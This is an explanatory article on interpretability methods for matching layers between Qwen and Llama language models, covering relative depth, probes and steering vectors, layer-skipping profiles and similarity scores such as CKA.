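# Matching Layers Between Qwen, Llama and Other Language Model Families

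## What it means for two layers to play the same role

Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama, from Meta, are two families of large language models, which are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run the models and record the numbers they compute while making a prediction. Interpretability researchers study these numbers and usually report their results for a specific layer. They might find, for instance, that a certain direction at layer 14 of a Qwen model tracks whether a statement is true. Someone who wants the same result in Llama has to decide which layer to examine. The two models often have different numbers of layers, and neither developer publishes a table of matching layers, so the choice depends on what it means for two layers to play the same role.

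### Decoder blocks and the residual stream

Qwen and Llama are both transformers built as a stack of decoder blocks, and "layer" here means one such block. At the bottom of the stack the model turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes up through the blocks, and every block makes two additions to it. First an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens and adds the result. Then a feed-forward network, which works on each token position separately, adds a result of its own. With $x_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$, this is

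$$u_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{\ell-1})), \qquad x_\ell = u_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(u_\ell))$$

where Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before each step. The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Its value after a given layer, which is that layer's activation, is the token's embedding plus everything that the attention and feed-forward steps have added so far. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it in these terms. After the last layer the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

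Because of this design, a layer's index means little outside its own model. Training adjusts the weights to improve the final prediction and does not tie a particular job to a particular index. One model can do in a single block what another does over three, because the blocks' outputs add up to much the same vector either way.

The individual numbers in the residual stream vector are no more comparable across models than the layer indices are. After folding the scale factors of the normalization steps into the neighboring weight matrices, one could rotate a model's entire residual stream and counter-rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it. This would change the numbers in the vector without changing the model's predictions. Position 200 in a Qwen vector therefore has no relation to position 200 in a Llama vector, even when the two vectors have the same length.

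### Layer counts, widths and relative depth

The width of the residual stream is the length of that vector.

| Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 896 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1,536 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 2,048 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5,120 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 5,120 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 |
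| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 5,120 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 5,120 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 2,560 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 60 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 |

The layer counts for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which do not give widths. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which covers programming models with the same architecture as Qwen2.5, gives the widths for sizes up to 32B. For Qwen3, the widths of the three smallest models come from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), and the width of Qwen3-8B comes from Qwen's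 configuration file. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) gives the widths of the two larger Qwen3 models and of Llama 3.2 3B, taken from their configuration files. The Qwen3.5 figures come from Qwen's model cards, and those for the three larger Llama sizes come from Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

A larger model does not always have more layers, even within a family. Qwen2.5-3B has eight more layers than Qwen2.5-7B. Among models of roughly 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 and Qwen3-8B has 36. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers and Qwen3-14B has 40, although they have the same width and nominal size.

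It pays to take these counts from the developer, because research papers get them wrong. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, list Qwen2.5-14B with 40 layers. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder reports both give 48, and so does *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), which describes a long-context version of the model. (Forty is the number of the model's query heads, one column over in Qwen's table.)

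Layer counts can also differ by one, which is easier to miss. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) gives Llama-3-8B "33 layers", while Meta gives 32. Counting the embedding as a layer would produce the extra one. If the paper's numbering starts at the embedding, its layer 16 is the output of the block that other authors number 15.

The usual way to put models of unequal depth on one scale is relative depth. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines it as

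$$\delta_\ell = \frac{\ell}{L-1}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\ell$ runs from 0 to $L-1$, so that the first layer sits at 0 and the last at 1. Take layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B. Its relative depth is 14/27, or 0.519. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the matching index is 0.519 × 31 = 16.1, which rounds to layer 16. For Qwen3-8B the same sum gives layer 18, and for Qwen2.5-14B layer 24. Anyone who trusted the figure of 40 layers for that last model would have landed on layer 20.

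Some authors divide by $L$ instead. Sadeghi and Becker place layer 14 of 32 at about 0.44 of the model's depth, while Raj's formula gives 0.45. The difference is trivial there but grows to a full layer at the top of the model.

Relative depth is a convention for describing a layer's position and does not indicate what the layer does. Rounding also leaves some layers unmatched. Converting all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B to layers of Llama 3.1 8B this way leaves four of Llama's 32 layers without a match.

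### Probes, steering vectors and the mean difference

Researchers use two similar-looking tools to find out what a layer holds and what it affects. To see how the tools differ, suppose the residual stream were only two numbers wide. At some layer, two short positive reviews have activations (7, 5) and (3, 1), and two short negative reviews have activations (5, 5) and (1, 1).

A probe is a linear classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. A high total indicates the trait. With weights 1 and −1, both positive reviews score 2 and both negative ones score 0. The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random example with the trait outscores a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and this probe gets a perfect 1.

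The mean difference is even simpler. It is the average activation with the trait minus the average without it, which here is (5, 3) − (3, 3) = (2, 0). It is a mediocre probe, because scoring along (2, 0) uses only the first number in each activation and puts only three of the four positive–negative pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.75.

A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to the residual stream while the model generates text, to change its behaviour. The mean difference, (2, 0), works well for this. Adding it to the negative reviews at (5, 5) and (1, 1) gives (7, 5) and (3, 1), which are exactly the activations of the two positive reviews. Moving (5, 5) the same distance along the probe's direction gives about (6.4, 3.6), which matches none of the four reviews.

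The mean difference is the usual steering vector in practice. Raj computes it from $N$ matched pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour such as flattery or refusal and one showing its opposite, and adds it at a chosen layer:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell} - h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right), \qquad x'_\ell = x_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

Here $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the activations for the two answers and $\alpha$ sets the strength. (Raj also rescales the vectors at each layer to a common length, which changes nothing in the principle.)

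Sadeghi and Becker show why the two tools part ways by placing them at the ends of one family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

in which $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma_W$ records how widely examples of the same class spread in each direction. When $\lambda$ is very large the spread drops out of the formula and the mean difference remains. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction tilts away from whatever varies for reasons unrelated to the trait. In the four-review example both classes spread along the diagonal, and the limit at $\lambda \to 0$ is exactly the probe with weights 1 and −1.

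They then measured the whole family in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-3-12B-it. They held the disturbance to unrelated text constant to keep the comparison fair. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

### Three senses of the same role

Two layers can play the same role in at least three senses, and each has to be shown separately.

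Two layers have similar geometry if texts that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Researchers measure this with similarity scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pairwise relations among examples and so works even when the layers have different widths. Two layers hold the same readable information if probes can recover the same properties from both. They have the same effect under intervention if adding corresponding vectors at each layer changes the two models' behaviour in the same way.

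These can give different results even on the four reviews. Suppose a second model has a layer with the same two numbers plus a third that tracks the length of the review. The positive reviews are now (7, 5, 0) and (3, 1, 100), and the negative ones are (5, 5, 100) and (1, 1, 0). Length dominates the distances, so all four reviews have a different nearest neighbour than before. A neighbour-based score would therefore show no similarity between the two layers, but the old probe, with weight 0 on the third number, still separates the classes perfectly.

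Suppose a third model has a layer that produces exactly the same activations as the first model's at the last token of each review. The two layers then have identical geometry, and the same information can be read from them. But suppose also that an earlier layer of the third model has already written the tone at another token, and the later blocks read it from there. Adding (2, 0) at the last token changes the first model's verdict from negative to positive but has no effect on the third model's. The intervention reveals this difference, but a similarity score or a probe would not.

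Real models show the same splits, though the evidence is uneven. Usama and Chang compared 16 models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so high similarity in the early layers is weak evidence of similarity in the later ones. A high score also doesn't prove that training has given two layers the same role, since pairs of randomly initialised models scored 0.864, while pairs of trained models scored 0.612.

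Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe for correctness, trained on one model and applied to another, was right 66% of the time. When they removed the directions the probe relied on from the activations, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, depending on the protocol. They conclude that the models share an encoding of correctness but do not use it.

The results don't support such a strong conclusion. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%, so the probe's accuracy was weak evidence that it had found the trait in the first place. Removing a probe's direction also may not remove the trait. In the four-review example, it changes the positive activations to (6, 6) and (2, 2) and leaves the negative ones unchanged, so the class averages still differ by (1, 1). A model that uses only the first number would keep half of the original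 difference.

Sadeghi and Becker offer a cleaner test because they transferred both probes and mean differences between models and compared each with the target model's own version. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its performance. But nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by Sadeghi and Becker's preset thresholds, so this is only a tendency.

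Raj's evidence is less direct because it concerns pairs of behaviours inside one model. The angle between two steering vectors predicted only modestly how far steering one behaviour would move the other, which also suggests that geometry is a weak guide to effect.

Which sense matters depends on the purpose. Monitoring Llama with a probe developed on Qwen requires a layer with the same readable information, while steering Llama requires a layer with the same effect. For steering, a high similarity score is not a substitute for testing the steering vector.

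### Mixed attention types in Qwen3.5

So far we have assumed that all layers are built alike and differ only in their learned weights. That is true of the dense Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, where every layer uses the same kind of attention, but not of Qwen3.5.

Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-9B describes the 32 layers as eight repetitions of a group of four, in which three layers use an attention step named Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses Gated Attention. Each layer also has a feed-forward network. That makes 24 layers of one type and 8 of the other. The cards for Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B show the same three-to-one pattern, although the last two models replace the single feed-forward network with a set of smaller "experts", only some of which are active for any one token. The later Qwen3.8-27B has the same ratio, as *Coordinated Mixed-Precision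 KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes it as having 48 linear-attention and 16 full-attention layers.

In full attention, the model compares the current token with every earlier token and takes a weighted mixture of their information, so it can retrieve a single name from thousands of tokens back. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention. The Keras documentation for *Qwen3_5Backbone model* describes it as recurrent, meaning that the layer keeps a running state and updates it at each token. The state stays the same size however long the text grows. According to Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.5 Brings Native Multimodality and Long Context to Small Open Models*, this compression loses fine detail and weakens exact retrieval over long distances, which the periodic full-attention layers are there to restore. That explanation comes from a company blog, while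 Qwen's model card presents the design as a gain in efficiency.

In MaxText, a library for training language models, a Qwen3.5 layer uses full attention when its index plus one is a multiple of a set interval. With an interval of four, the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5-9B are 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 and 31.

Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and the same width, so relative depth matches them index for index. But layer 16 of Llama can look up any earlier token, while layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B has only its running state. If Llama does an exact lookup at that layer, the nearest full-attention layers where Qwen3.5-9B could do the same are 15 and 19, at relative depths of 0.48 and 0.61. A rule based on depth alone cannot account for this, because it rounds to the nearest layer index regardless of the layer's type.

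How much this matters depends on whether we compare what each layer adds or the state after it. What a Gated DeltaNet layer adds may have no close counterpart in Llama. The state after layer 16 is more likely to have one, because it still contains whatever layer 15 retrieved through full attention, and a vector added to that state will pass through full attention at layer 19.

Some evidence suggests that the recurrent state loses little information. Sadeghi and Becker probed layer 14 of Qwen3.5-9B, a Gated DeltaNet layer, for three concepts. On average, the probe came within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer in a sweep of ten depths. None of these concepts requires exact lookup across a long text, so the result does not extend to traits that do.

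Any layer of Qwen3.5 is a reasonable candidate for matching when working with probes and steering vectors. Claims about what the layers themselves contribute are safer when they compare whole groups of four layers. For example, one could compare the change between the states after layers 11 and 15 with the change across a similar stretch of Llama. Qwen3.5-9B has only eight such groups, each covering about 0.13 of the model's depth.

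## Finding out what each layer does within one model

Relative depth only gives a layer's position, so researchers find out what each layer does by taking one model at a time and repeating the same measurement at every layer. The four main methods are removing or reordering layers, measuring how much each layer adds to the residual stream, decoding intermediate states into tokens, and training probes. Each method produces a curve over depth, so researchers can compare two models even when their layer counts and widths differ.

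### Skipping and swapping layers

Skipping layer $\ell$ means setting $x_\ell = x_{\ell-1}$, so the next block receives the state from one layer earlier. The researcher then compares the model with and without the layer, using a measure such as accuracy or loss. Loss rises as the model gives less probability to the correct next token.

Swapping means running two neighbouring layers in the opposite order. Let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ be what the two layers add to an incoming state $x$. The normal and swapped outputs are

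$$x + f(x) + g(x+f(x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x + g(x) + f(x+g(x))$$

Swapping two neighbouring layers leaves the output unchanged if each layer adds the same thing whether or not the other has run first. A swap therefore tests whether what one layer adds depends on the other, while skipping a layer tests whether the prediction depends on what that layer adds.

Neither test identifies the layer's function. If skipping a layer does little damage, the layer may contribute little, or another layer may supply the same information. If skipping it does a lot of damage, part of that may be because later layers receive a state unlike any they received in training.

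The choice of test text matters too, because a layer that has little effect on exam questions may still be essential for arithmetic. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reviews earlier layer-removal studies in which models tolerated skipping and swapping layers on most tasks but not on mathematics. In one of those studies, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without much effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

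### Measuring what each layer adds

The contribution of layer $\ell$ is the state after it minus the state before it, $c_\ell = x_\ell - x_{\ell-1}$. Csordás and colleagues compute its relative size and its direction:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert c_\ell\rVert}{\lVert x_{\ell-1}\rVert}, \qquad \cos_\ell = \frac{c_\ell\cdot x_{\ell-1}}{\lVert c_\ell\rVert\,\lVert x_{\ell-1}\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a vector's length. Suppose the state is (3, 4), which has length 5. A layer that adds (0.6, 0.8) has a relative size of 0.2 and a cosine of 1, because it strengthens what is already there. Adding (−0.6, −0.8) gives a cosine of −1 and erases part of the state. Adding (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the state, gives 0 and writes something new.

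Real layers can do several of these at once. A layer that adds (1.4, 0.2) strengthens the old feature and writes the new one equally, but its cosine is 0.71, so judged by cosine alone it appears only to strengthen the old feature.

The relative size also tends to shrink with depth simply because the stream grows. In an untrained model, every attention and feed-forward step adds a vector of about the same length, so each addition is a smaller share of the stream. If the additions are independent, the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of layers, and the relative size falls by about 29% between layer 20 and layer 40. A gradual decline like this is not evidence that the layers' role has changed, but a sudden drop is harder to explain this way.

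A small addition in a direction that later layers use can also matter more than a large one in a direction they don't use.

### Decoding intermediate states into tokens

After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalized state by an output matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step early:

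$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)\big)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_\ell$. The researcher compares $p_\ell$ with the model's final prediction by computing the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) or by counting how many of the top five tokens agree. The entropy of $p_\ell$ measures how uncertain the intermediate prediction is, and it is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

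If the lens gives the final answer at layer 20, the state at layer 20 already holds that answer in a form that the output matrix $W$ can decode. But an early state can hold a lot of information and still decode to nonsense, because training fits $W$ to the output of the last layer. A logit-lens curve is therefore much more informative about the late layers than about the early ones.

### Probing every layer for a concept

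Training a probe at each layer shows how early a property becomes readable. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this for early Qwen models, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, using nine sets of yes-or-no questions about facts, emotion and reasoning. They trained each probe on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

Probe accuracy rose at different depths for different properties. For statements about which country a city is in, accuracy rose sharply to nearly perfect. For hate speech, it levelled off in the first layers, at up to about 80%. On two reasoning tasks, it peaked in the middle of the model and then fell, and on one of these, StrategyQA, it never settled above 70%. A single probe curve therefore describes one property and is little guide to what the layer does in general.

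Jin and colleagues compared the three families at about 7 billion parameters and found that peak accuracies were similar but accuracy converged at different depths. This is evidence against matching layers by depth alone, but it is weaker than it looks because of how they define convergence. Their formula selects the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3% from the layer before. If a six-layer model has accuracies of 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, the plateau begins at layer 3 (counting from 0), but the formula returns layer 5, the last layer. A repeat of the sweep should instead record the first layer that comes within a fixed margin of the best accuracy.

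The point where the state is read and the precision of the weights can both shift a curve. Jin and colleagues read the state partway through each block, after attention and before the feed-forward network, so their reading for layer 14 comes half a block before that layer's output. They also found that storing Gemma-2B's weights in 8 bits delayed convergence, while using 16 bits instead of 32 made little difference. A comparison between Qwen and Llama should use the same reading point and precision for both.

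A probe curve has the limit that all probes share: the model may not use what the probe reads.

### The four stages of inference

Many researchers now group a language model's layers into stages. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed four stages, starting from experiments in which they skipped each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. The damage was worst at the two ends of the model and slight in the middle.

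The main skip and swap curves come from two older families, GPT-2 and Pythia. A 2025 revision extended the study to 16 models, including three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 3B) and two of Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B). The curves generally had the same shape on three standard benchmarks, and scores fell severely when the intervention affected the first or last layer.

The first stage is detokenization, in which early layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units such as whole words and names. As evidence, Lad and colleagues showed that attention to the previous five tokens falls with depth. The second stage is feature engineering, in which the model builds up information about meaning. They trained a probe to tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. In every model they tested, including those from Qwen and Llama, the probe's accuracy peaked around the middle layers and then declined.

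In the later layers the model turns these features into a prediction. Lad and colleagues looked for prediction neurons, which are feed-forward neurons whose output raises the scores of particular tokens, and suppression neurons, whose output lowers them. Prediction neurons mark the third stage, prediction ensembling, in which many components contribute to a set of plausible next tokens. Near the end, prediction neurons decline in number and suppression neurons become more common, which marks the fourth stage, residual sharpening, in which the model removes unlikely candidates.

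They tested the last stage by running each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating layers from the second half of the model made its final prediction more certain than the original's. Starting the block 80% to 90% of the way through the model also improved benchmark scores. These gains suggest that the layers refine the answer. Greater certainty alone would be weak evidence of this, since a model can be certain and wrong.

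The boundaries between the stages are loose. Lad and colleagues say that one layer may perform several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The preprint called the scheme a framework, but the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes it as a hypothesis.

The evidence for detokenization is the easiest to question. Csordás and colleagues object that less attention to the last five tokens could just mean that later layers attend to tokens further back, or to more tokens. Their experiments intervene directly on the layers and support a simpler division into two halves.

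### Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 under the same tests

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and on Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B. Unless they say otherwise, each result is based on ten grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of the contributions held steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Attention fell the most. The direction changed at the same point. After an early phase of strengthening, the layers mostly erased parts of the state until the middle, then switched abruptly to strengthening what was there. Such a sharp change is not what stream growth alone would produce. (Lad and colleagues found that feed-forward outputs get longer towards the end of the model. The two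 findings are compatible, because the stream grows too and Csordás and colleagues divide by its length.)

They then skipped a layer $s$ and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $\ell$ changed:

$$E_{s,\ell} = \frac{\lVert c_\ell - \bar c_\ell\rVert}{\lVert c_\ell\rVert}$$

where $\bar c_\ell$ is the contribution of layer $\ell$ when the model runs without layer $s$. They recorded the largest value over all tokens and prompts, to catch layers that matter only occasionally. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer from the first half changed what later layers did, but skipping one from the second half had a much smaller effect on them. The late layers still mattered for the prediction itself, about as much as the early ones.

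In a variant of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Almost no layer in the second half of the model had an effect, apart from a few at the very top. The logit lens also began to approach the final prediction around the midpoint. The researchers conclude that the first half gathers information for later tokens, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token.

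In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, skipping late layers also affected later tokens less than skipping early ones, but the difference was smaller than in Llama. The relative size of the layers' contributions also fell less in the late layers than it did in Llama, especially in the 14B model.

Another test shows a clearer difference between the families. Csordás and colleagues replaced the state of one token at one layer with an average state, removing the information specific to that token. If the answer stays the same, the layers above no longer need that information. On a simple arithmetic question, Llama needed the tokens until about the middle of the model, while the Qwen3 models needed them into later layers. The test used only a few prompts, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

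Qwen3-32B departs furthest from the Llama pattern. Its early layers seem to work independently, without building on what earlier layers computed at previous tokens. The model starts combining information across tokens around layer 40 of 64, and from then on the results of all the earlier layers seem to matter. A single layer brings in most of the information from the preceding text.

This is a serious problem for matching by depth, because the same relative depth can fall in different phases of two models' processing. Layer 40 of Qwen3-32B has a relative depth of 0.63, which corresponds to layer 50 of Llama 3.1 70B. By layer 50, Llama has largely stopped passing new information to later tokens, while Qwen at layer 40 is only beginning to collect it.

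The pattern also differs between sizes of Qwen3, with the 8B and 14B models resembling Llama more than they resemble Qwen3-32B. A profile of one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence about another.

Two further results make profiling easier. Models in neither family relied more on later layers when questions were harder or required more steps, so a profile from easy prompts should also hold for harder prompts of the same kind. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained further to follow requests, also had the same contrast between its first and second halves.

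### Importance in Qwen3 and Llama 3

Average damage gives a different view of the same two families. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, measured it in order to train models further on medical and mathematical text without harming their general abilities. Their method duplicates the layers that matter least for general knowledge and trains the copies. To find those layers, they skipped each one in turn and recorded the rise in average loss:

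$$I_\ell = \mathcal{L}_{\text{without layer } \ell} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{intact}}$$

The test text was 285 English and 295 Chinese multiple-choice exam questions.

In the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, the important layers were mostly among the first ten. In Llama 3 8B, importance was also highest in the early layers but was spread more widely, with noticeable values in the middle and upper layers. In all four models, the second-to-last layer was noticeably more important than the layers next to it.

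| Model | Layers | Least important layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 22, 23, 25, 27 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 28, 30, 31, 35 | 0.80–1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 26, 28, 29, 30 | 0.74–0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 22, 23, 24, 28 | 0.71–0.90 |

The table shows the layers that Zhang and colleagues chose to duplicate. The choice doesn't depend much on how they measure a layer's importance. On Qwen3-1.7B, they tried three other measures, based on gradients or on rankings of each layer's parts, and each picked four layers between 22 and 27.

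Csordás and colleagues found that Qwen3 made more use of its later layers than Llama did, although the results above could suggest the opposite. The two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues averaged the loss over exam questions, which mostly require the model to recall a fact and choose a letter. Csordás and colleagues looked for the largest effect on maths problems, which depend more on late layers. A layer that is rarely needed but sometimes vital will score low on an average and high on a maximum.

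Language may also explain part of the difference between the families. Just over half of the exam questions were in Chinese, which Zhang and colleagues say Llama supports poorly, so Llama's broader profile could partly reflect how it processes poorly supported languages. Running only the English questions would settle this.

The last layer is among the four least important in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but Lad and colleagues found that disturbing the last layer generally ruined benchmark performance. They tested Qwen2.5, not Qwen3, and used different questions, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. It would be unwise to assume that a new model's last layer is vital or expendable without testing it.

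Early layers may also match better by index than by relative depth. Layer 9, the tenth layer, is at a relative depth of 0.33 in Qwen3-1.7B, which corresponds to layer 12 in Qwen3-8B. If the important early layers are about the first ten in both models, converting by relative depth picks a layer past them. The evidence is weak, though, because Zhang and colleagues also found that importance spread out slightly as the models grew.

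### A profile of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B

Among pairs of similar size, these two models have the most overlapping evidence. The Llama rows from Zhang and colleagues are approximate because they used Llama 3 8B, which has the same number of layers as Llama 3.1 8B but different weights.

| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 36 |
| Most important layers on exam questions | Early, with a spread into the middle and upper layers (Llama 3 8B) | Mostly the first ten |
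| Least important layers on exam questions | 22, 23, 24, 28 (Llama 3 8B) | 26, 28, 29, 30 |
| Relative size of contributions | Sharp drop near the middle, rise in the last few layers | More stable in the later layers |
| Effect of skipping late layers on later tokens | Much weaker than for early layers | Weaker than for early layers, but with less contrast |
| How long the model needs a token's information | Until about the middle | For more of the model's depth |
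| Readability of word meaning | Gap; peaks near the middle in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Gap; peaks near the middle in Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B |
| Effect of swapping neighbours | Gap; smaller Llama 3.2 models only | Gap; smaller Qwen2.5 models only |

The profiles agree best on the layers that matter least for answering exam questions, which lie between about 0.7 and 0.9 of the depth in both models. The profiles diverge just past the middle. Layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B corresponds by relative depth to layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, but at that layer Llama is close to the point where it no longer depends on the separate input tokens, while Qwen probably depends on them for several more layers. A search for the counterpart of a mid-depth Llama layer should therefore cover several layers beyond 18 as well as those around it.

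Filling the gaps takes little compute for models of this size. A full skip profile needs one run of the test text through the intact model and one with each layer skipped, so 33 runs for Llama and 37 for Qwen. Contributions, logit-lens curves and probes need only the activations from a single run. Using the same English text for both models, half maths problems and half exam questions, would also remove the two biggest doubts about the comparison.

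## Comparing the representations of two models layer by layer

Profiles of single models show roughly where each kind of processing happens. To compare layers directly, researchers run the same texts through both models and measure how similarly each pair of layers, one from each model, arranges those texts. This tests only whether the two layers have similar geometry.

### From a set of texts to an affinity matrix

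The researcher runs a few thousand texts through the first model, saves the activation at the last token after every layer, and does the same with the second model. A similarity score then compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other. The resulting table is the affinity matrix:

$$A_{ij} = s(X_i, Y_j)$$

Here $X_i$ holds the activations of layer $i$ in the first model and $Y_j$ holds those of layer $j$ in the second, with one row per text, and $s$ is the score. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix has 28 × 32 = 896 entries. The activations for 2,048 texts take up about 1 GB at 16-bit precision, so the experiment needs few computing resources.

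The last token is convenient because attention gives it access to the whole text and because it ends at the same place in both models. Qwen and Llama split text differently, so earlier tokens, such as the tenth, may not cover the same characters in both. Some researchers instead average the representations of all tokens, which can give a different geometry.

If layers at similar relative depths are the most alike, the high scores form a band along the diagonal, from the first layers of both models to the last.

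### Mutual k-nearest neighbours

This score counts how often two layers agree on which texts are close together. For each text, find the $k$ nearest other texts at each layer, and take the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average over all $n$ texts:

$$M_k = \frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^{X}(i)\cap N_k^{Y}(i)\right|$$

where $N_k^{X}(i)$ is the set of text $i$'s nearest neighbours in the first layer and $N_k^{Y}(i)$ the set in the second. "Nearest" usually refers to cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two activations.

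Suppose that activations are two numbers wide, so that an angle is enough to describe each one, and that five texts have these angles:

| Text | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer in the first model | 0° | 10° | 25° | 70° | 90° |
| Layer in the second model | 40° | 50° | 90° | 100° | 125° |

With $k = 2$, the nearest neighbours of text A are B and C in both layers, so the layers agree fully on A. The same is true of B, D and E. The neighbours of text C are A and B in the first layer but D and E in the second. The layers therefore share 8 of the 10 neighbours, for a score of 0.8.

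That is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated layers would share $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours on average, which is 0.5 here. With 2,048 texts and $k = 10$, the chance level falls to about 0.005.

The score uses only the order of the distances. Moving text E from 90° to 120° in the first layer would leave it unchanged.

### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment compares all pairs of texts at once and takes account of distances as well as their order. First subtract the average activation from every row of $X$ and $Y$. Then compute $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, two tables with one entry for every pair of texts. An entry is large when both texts differ from the average in the same direction. Linear CKA is

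$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In other words, it is the cosine between the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1. Both tables are $n \times n$ whatever the widths of the layers, and rotating a model's residual stream leaves its table unchanged.

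### High scores from too few texts

Plain CKA gives high scores to unrelated data when there are far fewer texts than dimensions. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of random numbers to stand in for the representations of 200 texts in layers 8,192 dimensions wide. The CKA between them was 0.976. Random vectors with that many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so each text has a large dot product with itself and a tiny one with every other text. CKA compares the two sets' tables of dot products, and the score is high because both tables are nearly diagonal.

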